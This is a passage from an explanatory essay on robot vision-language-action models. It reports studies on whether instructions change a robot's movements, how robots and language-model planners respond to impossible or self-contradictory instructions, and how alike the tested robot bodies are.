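Jang and colleagues measured the influence of the words more directly. For each scene, they calculated the distance between the first chunk of movements a model produced for an instruction and the chunk it produced for an empty one. To measure chance variation, they repeated the same instruction with different random noise and set a threshold that 95 per cent of the resulting distances fell below. For their version of GR00T, the threshold was 1.18. The typical distance was 2.67 for a real instruction, 0.23 for "do something" and 0.18 for "xxx".

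They used the threshold to keep the arm still unless the words had changed the model's planned movement. This worked for five of the six models tested but failed for π0.5, whose movements on some real instructions were too similar to its movements with no instruction. With π0.5, the arm wrongly stayed still for 22 per cent of real instructions and moved in 34 per cent of the "xxx" trials.

### Instructions that no robot could follow

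Jang and colleagues gave the robot impossible instructions, including "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither version of GR00T ever stayed still in response, and in most trials the robot completed some other task. This happened because every recording in the training data shows a robot doing something, so the models had no examples of staying still.

Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six models from moving. Jang and colleagues also retrained GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty, vague or made of random letters. It then never completed a task on such inputs, but when the instruction named an object that was not there, it still completed some task 66 to 70 per cent of the time. It had learned to recognise a missing instruction but not to check whether the robot could carry out the one it was given. SayCan used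 a value function to make that check in 2022, and these models have no equivalent.

The same tendency appears in other tests. Jang and colleagues cite ICBench, in which models given instructions that contradicted the scene often carried out a plausible-looking task instead. The robots in *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) kept moving towards their original target after a condition the task depended on no longer held, and telling them to check first did not reliably help. For *RationalVLA* (2025), Song, Chen and colleagues built a dataset of more than 14,000 examples, including defective instructions that a model can learn to reject.

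Some robots use a language model as a planner that writes the steps for other programs to carry out. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested six planners on 6,069 instructions that a robot with one camera and one gripper should decline or question. "Does the orange smell bad?" requires a sense of smell, which this robot lacks, and "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" contradicts itself. The best planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0 per cent of the instructions, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, declined 16.5 per cent.

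The failures often involved ignoring the robot's body. GPT-5.4, for example, sometimes planned to squeeze or lift an object to detect something the robot had no sensor for. But when Yeke and colleagues added examples and a policy on when to decline, Gemini Robotics declined 93.6 per cent of a sample of the instructions. The planner could evidently apply facts about the robot's limits once the prompt allowed it to decline. The figure may overstate this ability, because the planner was supposed to decline every instruction in the test, so one that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

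A planner that correctly declines to smell an orange has connected "smell" with a capacity its body lacks, a sign of understanding that movement scores cannot provide. It learned the word without that capacity, much as blind people learn "sparkle".

### How much the bodies differ

Although these systems use many robots, they test the meaning claim on a narrow range of bodies, because most of the robots are arms with a gripper or hand. Lin and colleagues surveyed 33 published descriptions of robot arms and found that 30 had six or seven joints. Sridhar and colleagues point out that their simulated robots also had the same range of scenes, tasks and camera positions. Suzuki and colleagues tested a humanoid, but its legs stayed still. The Vermont group's quadruped, hinged cylinders and rolling balls differed far more from one another.

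The way engineers represent robots' movements also makes the bodies seem more alike than they are. Recording only the gripper's movements hides differences among arms, and treating a hand as a gripper discards most of what its fingers do. A shared language model may work well partly because engineers have already described every body's movements in nearly the same terms.

The words are similarly biased, because people, or models trained on people's writing, describe what the robots do with verbs that suit human hands. *RDT2* (2026) tests new robots, scenes, objects and instructions together, and its tasks include picking things up, wiping, shaking and pressing a key. An arm with a gripper can do all of these, and a person can easily name them. The recordings contain few actions that would be natural for a snake-shaped or ball-shaped robot, and people may have no words for some of those actions.

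A stronger test would train one model on an arm, a legged robot and a wheeled robot, using instructions that all three can carry out, such as "touch the red box" and "stay away from the door". It would then change the instruction while keeping the scene the same. If all three robots switched tasks equally reliably, the same words would be guiding very different bodies. If one lagged even after longer training, that would support the learnability claim in a way that comparing two similar arms cannot.
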